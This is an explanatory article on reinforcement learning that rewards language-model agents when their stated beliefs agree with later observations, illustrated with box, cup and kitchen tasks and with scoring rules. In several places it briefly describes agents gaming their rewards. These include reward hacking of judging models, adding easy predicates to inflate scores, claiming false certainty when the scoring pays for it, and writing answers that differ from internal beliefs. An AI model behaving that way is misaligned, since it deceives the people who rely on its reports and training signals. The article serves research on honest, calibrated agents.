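# Training agents on whether their beliefs match later verified observations

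## An agent that must act on what it cannot see

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Most agents see only part of the world they act in, so they have to form beliefs about the rest. A later observation sometimes shows whether a belief was right. Researchers have begun to use these observations to train agents, raising the reward when a belief agrees with what the agent later observes and lowering it when the two conflict.

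Suppose an agent must get a key from one of four closed boxes, opening one box per step. It believes the key is in box 2, opens it and finds it empty. If it revises its belief, it tries the other boxes. If it doesn't, it may open box 2 again, and every later step rests on the same mistake. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, describe this failure in agents built on language models: the agent stays confident after seeing the empty box, keeps inspecting the wrong place and moves further from its goal. They call the growing gap between belief and fact "belief drift".

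### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought work on POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence. The model has a set of states, each describing everything about the world that matters to the task. Here the state is which box holds the key, and it is hidden because the agent never sees it directly. The agent has a set of actions (open box 1, 2, 3 or 4), and after each action it receives an observation ("key" or "empty"). A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. In the example the key stays in its box, so the state never changes. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing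 o after action a has led to state s′. The reward is a number that measures success, say 1 for getting the key and 0 otherwise.

The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. A policy that uses only the latest observation would do badly here, because "empty" is the same observation whichever box the agent has just opened. The agent also needs some memory of what it has done.

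Kaelbling and colleagues define the agent's belief as a probability for every state, because an agent that remembers only its best guess does not know how unsure it is. Their robot in an office building may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and it may then do better to read a sign on the wall than to set off. If the agent computes the probabilities correctly, its history contains no further information about the current state of the world. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

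The computation is Bayes' rule. *QMDP-Net* (2017), a paper on planning with neural networks, has it in one line:

$$b_t(s') = \eta \; O(s', a_t, o_t) \sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s')\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for how the action may have changed the world. The factor O then weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

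For the four boxes, the agent starts with no information and gives each box a probability of 1/4. It opens box 2 and sees "empty". That observation has probability 0 if the key is in box 2 and probability 1 if the key is anywhere else. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 leaves 1/3 each for boxes 1, 3 and 4. A second empty box would leave 1/2 each for the last two, and a third would show that the key is in the remaining box. These numbers are the exact posterior, the probability of each hidden state given all the evidence so far.

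The same rule works when actions can fail. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, or leaves it in place if the end of the corridor blocks it. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/3 on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. It should then assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Square 1 keeps some probability because both moves may have failed.

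Updating a belief is easy when there are few states, but finding the best policy is hard. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that exact planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, which means no known method solves every case quickly as problems grow. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Agents built on language models usually write down what they take to be true rather than apply Bayes' rule. In the work of Tang and colleagues, the belief is a list of statements about the task, each true or false, which they point out is not a posterior in the POMDP sense. They still use the list as a posterior would be used, to summarise older observations, so their prompt gives the model its previous belief, the current observation and only its two latest actions. If the model wrongly writes that the key is in box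 2, it may soon be unable to see the observation that refuted this.

Such a stated belief can be a list of facts, a forecast or a probability. The exact posterior is the standard for what the evidence supports, and a simulator that has the rules of the task can sometimes compute it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a task much like the boxes, in which a red cylinder sits under one of four cups. Once the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, the simulator's posterior is 1/2 for each of the other two cups.

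### Learning from a reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward. An episode is one complete run at a task. In long tasks, the reward often comes only at the end of the episode, as a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

Write π for the policy and θ for its adjustable parameters, which in a language model are the network's weights. J(θ) is the reward the policy earns on average. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that J rises:

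$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here h with subscript t is the history at step t, and y is everything the agent writes at that step: its stated belief, reasoning and action. A, the advantage, is how much better the episode went than some baseline. The term after A is the change in the weights that would make this output more likely. Training therefore makes the episode's outputs more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The idea goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which showed that updates of this type move the weights along the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate reward and in some with delayed reward.

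The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an episode will go, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt i with reward R,

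$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation. When only the outcome earns reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises distance from a reference model. With 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeekMath* used it to raise a model of 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Those problems hide nothing from the model, which has the whole question in front of it.

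Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all the attempts agree. In a group of sixteen attempts, a single success gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas eight successes get 1.00 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason, along with its drawback: rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most instructive ones, then count for less. A worse problem arises when every attempt earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) observes that this happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard for the model.

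### Why the final reward does not separate beliefs from actions

Suppose the key is in box 4 and an episode ends after three openings. Here are five attempts the agent might make, with the advantages GRPO would assign.

| Attempt | Stated belief after box 2 turns out empty | Boxes opened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key is in 1, 3 or 4 | 2, 1, 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | The key is in 1, 3 or 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | −0.82 |
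| 3 | The key is in 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | The key is in 1, 3 or 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | The key is certainly in 4 | 2, 4 | 1 | +1.22 |

Attempts 2, 3 and 4 failed for different reasons. In attempt 2, the agent acted on a sound belief and was unlucky. In attempt 3, its belief was wrong. In attempt 4, its belief was right, but it opened box 2 again anyway. All three attempts get −0.82 on every token. In attempt 5, the agent made a claim that the evidence did not support (the posterior for box 4 was 1/3), yet the attempt gets the same credit as attempt 1. The opening move is identical in all five attempts, but it is reinforced twice and penalized three times. The same problem appears in Sin and colleagues' cups example, where two episodes begin with the same two sensible lifts and end in different guesses. GRPO gives the lifts opposite credit depending on which guess was lucky.

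Tang and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient "cannot distinguish" a bad belief update from a poor action. This is true of a single episode, but too strong as a claim about many episodes. An agent that never repeats a box finds the key within three openings 3/4 of the time, while an agent stuck on box 2 finds it 1/4 of the time. Over enough episodes, the better habit collects more reward, so training favours it. But this can take many episodes. Tang and colleagues argue that if the steps are only weakly correlated, the variance of the gradient estimate grows at least roughly in proportion to episode length.

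Training on the final reward leaves some false confidence uncorrected, however long it continues. Suppose an agent says it is certain that the key is in one of the remaining boxes, opens that box, and moves on if it is empty. It will find the key exactly as often as an agent that admits it does not know where the key is. The final reward affects beliefs only through the actions they lead to, and here both agents' actions are equally good.

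The experiments fit this more moderate reading. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text with episodes of up to 30 steps, Tang and colleagues report that a small language model succeeded 4.1% of the time when only prompted and 72.8% after GRPO training on the final outcome. So an agent can learn a great deal from a final reward in a partly hidden world. Sin and colleagues saw much smaller gains when they trained three vision-language models for up to 50 updates. GRPO on the outcome added 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0 percentage points on new games from the training tasks, and accuracy fell in five of six cases on two benchmarks outside those tasks. The two results do not conflict, because the ALFWorld models were trained for longer, with 150 updates.

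### From a belief to a penalty

The alternative is to give the belief a signal of its own, at the step where the agent formed it. That signal passes through four links:

1. The agent holds a belief: the key is in box 2.
2. The belief implies a prediction: whoever opens box 2 will see a key.
3. A verifier, which is whatever settles the claim, supplies the verified value. Here it is a rule that reads the next observation, and the value is "empty".
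4. Prediction and value disagree, so the agent pays a penalty, and training makes that belief less likely in that situation.

ReBel, the training algorithm of Tang and colleagues, rewards agreement between the second link and the third.

When the belief is a set of probabilities, Bayes' rule already includes a prediction of what the agent will observe. An agent with 1/4 on each box should expect box 2 to be empty with probability 3/4, which is also the divisor in the update. It has therefore made no mistake if the box is empty. An agent that was certain of box 2 gave "empty" a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the agent needs some outside correction to revise its belief.

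Applying the chain to the table separates some of what the final reward combined. Attempt 3 is penalized for its belief when box 2 turns out to be empty again. Attempt 2 is not penalized for its belief, and neither is attempt 4, whose mistake was in its action. Attempt 5 also avoids a penalty, even though its claim about box 4 was a guess. The box did hold the key, so a simple check for agreement would reward the guess in full.

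Training an agent this way raises four questions. Which beliefs can be checked, when finding box 2 empty doesn't show whether the key is in box 1 or box 3? How should training score a mismatch so that an agent that honestly reports a one-in-three chance does better than one that claims certainty and happens to be right? How does it affect learning if the deciding observation arrives twenty steps late? And does such training guarantee any limit on how far the agent's beliefs can move from the facts?

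## What the agent claims, and which claims can be checked

A verifier can check only the beliefs an agent has expressed. The form in which the agent expresses them limits how much doubt it can show and what an observation could prove wrong.

### Five forms of belief

In the four-cup task, after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely to hide the red cylinder.

In ReBel, Tang and colleagues fix a list of true-or-false statements, or predicates, in advance, and the agent states its belief by marking each one, such as "the cylinder is under cup 2", with a 1 or a 0. These marks are easy to check, but they don't let the agent express uncertainty. An agent that can't choose between cups 2 and 4 can mark both 1, although there is only one cylinder, or both 0, although one of them must hide it. A theoretical appendix mentions a third value, "unknown", for grouping similar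 steps, but the main text defines the belief with only two.

Sin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), requires the agent to list every answer it still considers possible. After the two lifts, "Possible: cups 2, 4" is exact. "Possible: cup 4" is too narrow, because it rules out an answer that the evidence allows, and "Possible: all" is too wide. The agent can now express doubt, but not how likely each answer is. The exact set would still be cups 2 and 4 even if the cylinder were under cup 2 nine times in ten.

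A forecast concerns the next observation, not the hidden state behind it, so an agent can correctly forecast that a test will fail and be wrong about why. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that repair software, where the hidden state includes which functions are broken and what an edit would break. Before each command, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of what it has established, a forecast, and the word "trust" or "abstain". The forecast has two fields: whether the check will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will finish without an error. Writing "trust" commits the agent to its forecast, even if it forecasts failure. An agent that abstains still writes the forecast and runs the command, but does not commit to the forecast. Ge and colleagues include this choice because a reward for accuracy alone would encourage guessing where the agent cannot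 know the state of the code.

In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the agent expresses degrees of doubt in words. It consists of two models that play text games together. One model keeps a list of single facts about the game, and the other uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose actions. Each fact carries one of seven markers. "Confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact this turn. "Almost certain" means that it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing against it since. "Probable" means that a strong pattern suggests the fact. "Possible" is for places the agent has not visited but has some reason to wonder about. The three markers below these are "unlikely", "doubtful" (there is evidence against the fact) and "unknown" (there is no evidence).

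The intermediate degrees of certainty seem to help. When Singh and colleagues limited the belief model to "confirmed" and "unknown", average success over three kinds of game fell from 79.3% to 65.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.8% to 68.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The full method also beat agents trained by PPO to output actions directly, which averaged 74.0% and 58.3%. But on cooking games, the larger direct agent did better than the full method, with 75.5% against 69.0%.

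It is less clear whether the words are calibrated. To test this, Singh and colleagues converted each word to a probability, with "confirmed" near 1, "possible" at 0.5 and "unknown" at 0, and had a judging model mark the claims true or false. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time. But 68% of the claims marked "unknown" at steps 0 to 4 were also true, as were 54% at steps 10 to 15. Singh and colleagues interpret this as underconfidence, though some of it probably comes from the conversion, because having no evidence for a claim is not the same as giving it a probability of zero. The average squared error between probability and truth fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by giving every claim a probability of one half, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below the 0.25 of random guessing.

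In the fifth form, the agent writes no belief. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, train language models on Twenty Questions, a game in which the agent finds a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the trainers prompt the model with "Is the secret" and record the probability it gives to the correct word coming next. The reward for the question is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, or zero if the probability fell. If a model's probabilities matched the exact posterior in the cups task, finding nothing under cup 1 would raise the probability of the right cup from 1/4 to 1/3 and give a reward of log(4/3), or 0.29. Then finding nothing under cup 3 would raise it to 1/2 and give a reward of 0.41.

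This measurement needs the correct answer, so it is available only in training, but it still seems useful there. On secret words held out from training, success rose from 16.5% under ordinary GRPO to 24.8% with it for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and from 24.4% to 33.7% for one of 4 billion. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) had already used the same idea, rewarding each question by how much its answer improved the model's log score on the true state of the world.

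### Agreement, coherence, honesty and curiosity

These systems mostly score agreement between a belief and something outside it. Other properties of a belief sound similar to agreement but don't always occur with it.

One of them is coherence. An agent that places the key in box 2, rules out the other boxes and sets off to open box 2 is perfectly coherent, even if the key is in box 4. Singh and colleagues reward the handling of new evidence and the truth of the belief separately. For the first, a judging model compares the old belief, the new observation and the new belief, and the reward is

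$$r^{\text{track}} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

The first factor is the share of newly observed facts that the agent recorded correctly. The second falls as the agent keeps more old claims that the observation contradicts. If an observation reveals four new facts, and the agent records three of them correctly but keeps one contradicted claim among its ten, the reward is 3/4 × 9/10, or 0.675. For truth, the judge compares the claims with the real state of the game and gives half credit when the fact is right but the certainty word is wrong. Six correct claims, two half-correct ones and two false ones would earn 0.7. An agent can get a perfect tracking score and still hold a false belief that no observation has contradicted yet.

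A quarter of the total belief reward is for using all seven certainty words about equally often, to stop the agent from labelling everything the same way. Late in a game, when the agent has confirmed most of what matters, this must conflict with accuracy.

An agent's actions can also conflict with its stated beliefs. Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's belief line still listed several possible answers. Untrained models committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the benchmark. The belief line may have been correct each time, so checking it against the facts might not have exposed the problem.

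An agent is honest towards a listener when it reports what it takes to be true. Suppose a model's internal probabilities favour cup 2 but it writes "cup 4", and the cylinder is under cup 4. A verifier that compares words with facts passes this report, and it fails an honest agent that was mistaken. Agreement with the facts therefore does not measure honesty, though rewarding it may encourage honesty in some settings.

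Curiosity bonuses do nearly the opposite of a consistency reward. In their common form, they reward an agent for observations it failed to predict, which pushes it to explore. An agent that was certain the object was in box 2 and finds the box empty would earn a curiosity bonus, but a consistency reward would give it nothing for that claim. If a box contained a flickering random display, the agent could keep earning curiosity bonuses forever by watching it. The reward used by Auzina and colleagues is somewhere between the two, because the model earns it for learning something new, but only if the new information moves the model towards the right answer.

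### A clean mug and a list of groceries

Agreement also depends on which part of the belief one compares. Tang and colleagues print one complete episode in which a ReBel agent on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, has to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. At each step, the agent's belief includes the phase of the task, the locations of the objects it has found, the places it has visited and a sentence predicting what it will see next.

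| Step | Action | What the agent expected | What it observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to countertop 1 | Nine items, including a mug | Six items, no mug; one match |
| 2 | Go to countertop 2 | Eight items, including mug 2 | Seven items, including mug 1 |
| 3 | Take mug 1 | It picks up the mug | It picks up the mug |
| 4 | Go to the sink | Nine items, mostly food and cutlery | A glass bottle and a spatula |
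| 5 | Clean the mug | The same nine items in the sink | It cleans the mug |
| 6 | Go to the coffee machine | A long list of food and cutlery | Nothing there |
| 7 | Put the mug in, with a command the game does not accept | Much the same long list | Nothing there |
| 8 | Move the mug to the coffee machine | Much the same long list | The task succeeds |

The outcome is visible for seven of the eight predictions, and of those only the third is right. The most striking failures are at steps 5 and 7, where the agent had just seen what was in the sink and on the coffee machine but predicted items that were not there.

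The rest of the agent's belief is accurate, however. The agent records that mug 1 is on countertop 2 and, after picking it up, that the mug is in its hand. Its list of visited places is correct, and it moves from finding the mug to cleaning it to placing it. The position of the mug matters for this task, and the groceries don't. Whether a prediction is correct also depends on how finely one reads it. The prediction at step 2 is wrong as a full list of items but right that there is a mug on countertop 2.

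The consistency reward compares predicates, not sentences, and the structured fields are accurate where the free text is poor. This suggests that the reward covered something like the fields but not the free-text sentence. Tang and colleagues do not list the predicates they scored, however, and the prompt they print for ALFWorld doesn't help identify them. It has the agent report a product number and phases such as "browsing" and "buying", which belong to their shopping benchmark, whereas the mug agent reports phases such as "find" and "transform". One episode is also weak evidence about a method, but it does show that a high success rate, such as the 93.2% that ReBel reached on these tasks, need not mean that the agent predicts its surroundings well.

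Training may have reinforced the wrong predictions. ReBel gives the same credit to everything the agent writes at a step, so if this episode did better than its comparison group, training made the predictions of nonexistent groceries more likely along with the useful fields. The five systems differ a good deal in this respect.

| System | What the score compares | What training makes more or less likely |
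|---|---|---|
| ReBel (Tang and colleagues) | Predicates with later observations | The whole output of the step: belief, reasoning and action |
| ANTE (Ge and colleagues) | The forecast with the result of the command, and the decision to trust it | The forecast through a loss of its own; the reasoning, decision and action through the advantage |
| RLVB (Sin and colleagues) | The action with what a teacher using the exact posterior would do | The whole turn, including the belief line |
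| Agent-BRACE (Singh and colleagues) | Claims with the true state and the latest observation | The output of the belief model |
| ΔBelief-RL (Auzina and colleagues) | The probability of the right answer before and after a question | The question |

Ge and colleagues are the most careful here, giving the one-sentence summary no training signal in this phase because nothing checks it. In RLVB, the main reward does not depend on the belief line, but training still changes the line because it is in the same turn as the action.

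### When an observation can settle a claim

Suppose the agent with four boxes wants the key to open a door at the end of a corridor. If it is about to open box 2 and believes the key is inside, its next observation will settle the claim. It can check its belief that the key fits the door only after finding the key and walking down the corridor. It may never check its belief that box 3 is empty, because it would have to open box 3, and it has no reason to do so if it finds the key in box 1. If it believes somebody moved the key last night, in a world where moving a key leaves no trace, nothing it does can settle whether that is true.

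Where a claim falls in this order depends partly on the verifier. Suppose there is only one key and the agent finds it in box 1. A verifier that applies the rules of the task can conclude that the key is not in box 3, although nobody has opened that box. A verifier that looks for the words "box 3" in the observation will miss this. If a simulator keeps a record of its past, the

 record could even be used to check a claim about what happened last night. Whoever trains the agent may therefore be able to check claims that the agent never can.

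No single observation can refute an uncertain claim such as "the key may be in box 3", because the claim is consistent with both outcomes. Checking such claims requires either counting how often they come true over many cases or scoring the probabilities the agent gives.

ReBel handles the first distinction, between what the next observation can settle and what it cannot, with an observability mask. For each of the K predicates at step t, the mask m is 1 if the next observation can check that predicate and 0 if it can't. The indicator C is 1 if the belief about predicate k agrees with the observation and 0 if it conflicts. The consistency reward is the share of checkable predicates on which the two agree:

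$$r_t^{\text{cons}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k}\, C_{t,k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k}} \qquad \text{if } \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k} > 0$$

Suppose that the agent opens box 2 and reads: "You open box 2. It is empty. You are carrying nothing."

| Predicate | Belief | Mask | Verified value | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 2 is unlocked | True | 1 | True | 1 |
| The key is in box 2 | True | 1 | False | 0 |
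| The agent is carrying something | False | 1 | False | 1 |
| The key is in box 3 | False | 0 | – | – |
| The key fits the door | True | 0 | – | – |

Two of the three checkable claims agree with the observation, so the reward is 2/3. Without the mask, the last two claims would have to count as wrong, which gives 2/5, or as right, which gives 4/5, with no evidence for either. These claims, about box 3 and the door, add nothing to the reward for now. ReBel keeps unsettled claims in a pending buffer until a later observation shows whether they are right.

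The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which weights every predicate equally. The agent gets two thirds of the reward even though its one mistake concerns the only thing that matters. Adding two more easy predicates would raise the reward to 4/5 without improving the agent. In ReBel, the designer fixes the list, so the agent cannot add easy predicates to it. Agents that write their own claims, as in Agent-BRACE, have more freedom to add easy ones, although Singh and colleagues restrict this by requiring every belief to cover the agent's location, exits, inventory, goal objects and progress.

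Beliefs are also hard to check because they describe the world before the action, while the observation arrives afterwards. At step 3 of the mug episode, the agent correctly believed that the mug was on countertop 2, and then it picked the mug up. The belief is false in the new state of the world, but the sentence reporting that the agent took the mug from countertop 2 confirms it. Tang and colleagues define C as support for the belief after the world has changed, and it is not obvious whether this belief should count as supported.

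The ReBel paper gives two versions of the reward formula for a step on which nothing can be checked. In the main text, the reward is undefined, so that the agent isn't penalized for a lack of evidence. In the appendix, it is 0, the same as for a step on which every checked claim was wrong. The two versions may have similar effects, because ReBel adds up the rewards over the remaining steps of an episode, and leaving a term out of a sum is the same as adding zero. In both versions, only a step with something to check can earn reward, which gives the agent some reason to prefer actions that test the beliefs that are more likely to be right.

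For software, Ge and colleagues make finer distinctions. Before a command runs, a fixed rule labels the step epistemic if it runs something that can produce a result, such as a test or a script that reproduces the bug. All other steps, such as editing a file, are pragmatic. A step is verifiable if the agent wrote its belief in a readable form and the verifier can extract an outcome from the computer's response. It is conclusive only if a check has also passed or failed. An edit that runs without an error is verifiable, because the agent had forecast whether the command would finish cleanly, but it is not conclusive. The same is true of a test that crashes before it gives a result.

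Training uses every verifiable step to improve the agent's forecasts, but only conclusive steps to score its decisions to trust them. This seems sensible, since an agent could otherwise appear to have good judgement by trusting its forecasts that trivial commands will run. Even a conclusive result settles only a narrow claim. Ge and colleagues give the example of a date-parsing bug in a repository with 242 tests, where the obvious edit makes the failing test pass but breaks a neighbouring one. The pass confirms the forecast that this test would pass, but doesn't show that the bug is properly fixed.

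### Verifiers and their weak points

No verifier can check every kind of claim, and each makes its own demands.

| Verifier | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that reads the next observation | Observations in a predictable format and a rule for each claim | Claims in free wording; anything out of view |
| A test that the agent runs | Code that runs and a test of the right behaviour | Behaviour that the test does not cover |
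| The true state in a simulator | Access to what is hidden from the agent | Claims that are true but that the evidence did not support |
| The exact posterior | A simulator that can weigh every possible hidden state | Worlds with too many or unknown possibilities |
| A resolved event, such as an election | Time, and clear terms for deciding the outcome | Long delays; disputed or cancelled events |
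| A judging model | A capable model and something to compare the claim with | Misreadings, and outputs that exploit them |
| A learned reward model | Many steps labelled as helpful or harmful | Errors in the labels; unfamiliar situations |

The main trade-off is that the more freely the agent can word its claims, the less reliably they can be checked. A short program can match "mug 1: in hand" with the report that the agent has picked up mug 1, but it can't easily check "the mug ought to be somewhere near the sink". Researchers who want to keep free text tend to use a judging model, or to turn both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and measure how close they are. Ge and colleagues object that such comparisons only approximate correctness and that judge-based rewards invite reward hacking, in which the agent learns to get high scores from the judge without being right. They avoid these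 problems by restricting the forecast to a few fixed values that a program can read.

The evidence from Agent-BRACE is mixed on this point. When Singh and colleagues removed both judged rewards, average success fell from 79.3% to 75.3%. Success fell by 9 percentage points on treasure hunts and 16 on quests, but rose by 13 on cooking games. The agent did learn something from the judged rewards, but it didn't help in every type of game. The same judging model was also used to label claims as true or false for the calibration figures above, so those figures are not an independent check on what the agent learned from these rewards.

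A learned reward model predicts where a step leads, and this prediction replaces the judge's opinion. *PRInTS* (2025) trains such a model for agents that look for information over many steps. To label a step, it has an agent finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares how often the attempts reach the known answer. If three of eight attempts succeed from before the step and six of eight from after it, the label is +0.375. With so few attempts, the standard error of that difference is about 0.23, so many labels will depend heavily on chance. *PRInTS* uses an adaptive weight to limit the influence of noisy labels. The label also measures progress rather than truth, so a step based on a false belief will get a positive label if it happens to lead towards the answer.

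### Truth or evidence

Even when a verifier has perfect access to the facts, the trainer must choose whether it compares the agent's belief with the truth or with what the agent's evidence justified. Sin and colleagues illustrate the difference with four turns the agent might take after lifting cups 1 and 3.

| Stated belief | Action | Score from a judge who sees the answer | Posterior score for the belief | Posterior score for the action |
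|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 2 or 4 | Lift cup 2 | 1/2 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Any cup | Lift cup 2 | 1/4 | −2.64 | 0.00 |
| Cup 2 or 4 | Answer "cup 4" | 1/2 | −0.07 | −7.42 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | 1 or 0 | −9.92 | −7.42 |

The judge's score is the share of the named cups that hide the cylinder. If the cylinder is under cup 4, an agent that names only cup 4 gets 1, and an agent that correctly leaves two cups open gets 1/2. Scoring beliefs against the exact posterior reverses this order. The agent that leaves two cups open loses almost nothing, while the agent that guesses cup 4 gets a belief score of −9.92 whether or not it is right. Answering "cup 4" at this point also gets an action score of −7.42 in both cases, because a teacher that plans with the posterior would lift another cup first. Sin and colleagues trained their main agent on the action score alone and tested the belief score as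 a variant.

Their objection to the judge is right about any single episode in which the guess succeeds, but it needs some qualification over many episodes. The cylinder is under cup 2 half of the time, and then the guess scores 0. The guess therefore averages 1/2, which is what the open belief scores every time. So the judge does not favour guessing in the long run, but in each episode luck determines whether it pushes the agent toward guessing or away from it. This is still a problem for an agent whose main fault is answering too early.

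Comparing a belief with a later observation has the same defect, because it gives full marks to the agent that was certain of box 4 and happened to be right. Tang and colleagues also use truth as the standard when they define belief drift as the distance between the agent's belief and the true state. By that definition, even a perfect reasoner may show some drift until it has seen enough evidence.

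To compute the posterior with Bayes' rule, the simulator also needs the starting probability of every possible hidden state and the probability of each observation in that state. In Sin and colleagues' tasks, each action has only one possible result in a given hidden state, so the simulator only has to rule out states that conflict with what the agent has seen, and it never rules out the true one. If observations were unreliable, the evidence could favour the wrong cup, and an agent that followed it would match the posterior but be wrong about the hidden state.

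Listing every hidden state is easy for four cups but soon becomes impossible in larger worlds. The kitchen in the mug episode has 25 places where an object might be, so ten objects can be arranged in 25¹⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion. If the position of one object reveals nothing about the others, a simulator can track each object separately without listing every arrangement, but many worlds don't meet that condition. For a software repository, it is hard even to say what the list would contain. Sin and colleagues reached this limit with RoboQuest, a benchmark of tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. They had no exact posterior there, so they counted how many of the task's requirements the agent's observations had met and used language models to judge the belief lines.

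Most agents work in worlds of this second sort, where claims are checked against the truth or whatever part of it an observation reveals. The lucky guess scored as well as the open belief because the judge counted true claims. If the agent states probabilities instead, a different scoring rule, applied against the same truth, can give the open belief a higher score on average.

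## How a mismatch is scored

The simplest score, which ReBel uses, is the share of checked claims that agree with the observation. Suppose the agent with four boxes has often found keys in box 2, so its evidence gives a 70% chance that the claim "this key is in box 2" is true. The agent should mark the claim true, because that will agree with the observation 70% of the time, compared with 30% for marking it false. But it should also mark the claim true if the chance were 51% or 99%, so the mark doesn't show how likely the claim was.

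Letting the agent state a probability does not solve this by itself. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the key is in box 2. It states a probability q and receives a reward of q if the key is there and 1 − q if it isn't. Its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the agent does best by claiming certainty.

The count can even favour a belief that cannot be true. Suppose box 2 has turned out empty and the key is equally likely to be in box 1, 3 or 4. An agent that picks one of these boxes and marks the other two as empty gets all three claims right a third of the time and only one right otherwise, so its average share is 5/9. An agent that marks all three boxes as empty always gets two claims right, which gives it a higher share of 2/3, even though the key must be in one of them.

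### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Write q for the probability the agent states, p for the probability that the claim is true given the agent's evidence, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If S(q, y) is the reward, the average reward is

$$\bar S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

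The rule is proper if no report earns more on average than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. Strictness matters because a reward of 1 for every report is also proper but gives the agent no reason to be accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery for the idea and defines it for a loss that the agent tries to minimize, which only changes the sign.

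Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, credit the two best-known rules to Glenn Brier, who published in a weather journal in 1950, and to I. J. Good, who published in 1952. The Brier reward is minus the squared error, −(q − y)². Its average is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; -p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting p. If the chance is 0.7, an honest report scores −0.21 on average. Reporting 1 scores 0 seven times in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages −0.30.

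Good's logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gives a claim probability q, the reward is log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false. If the claim is true with probability p, the average reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the average is highest at q = p.

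Here are the average rewards for different reports of a claim that has a 70% chance of being true.

| Report | Reward that pays q or 1 − q | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

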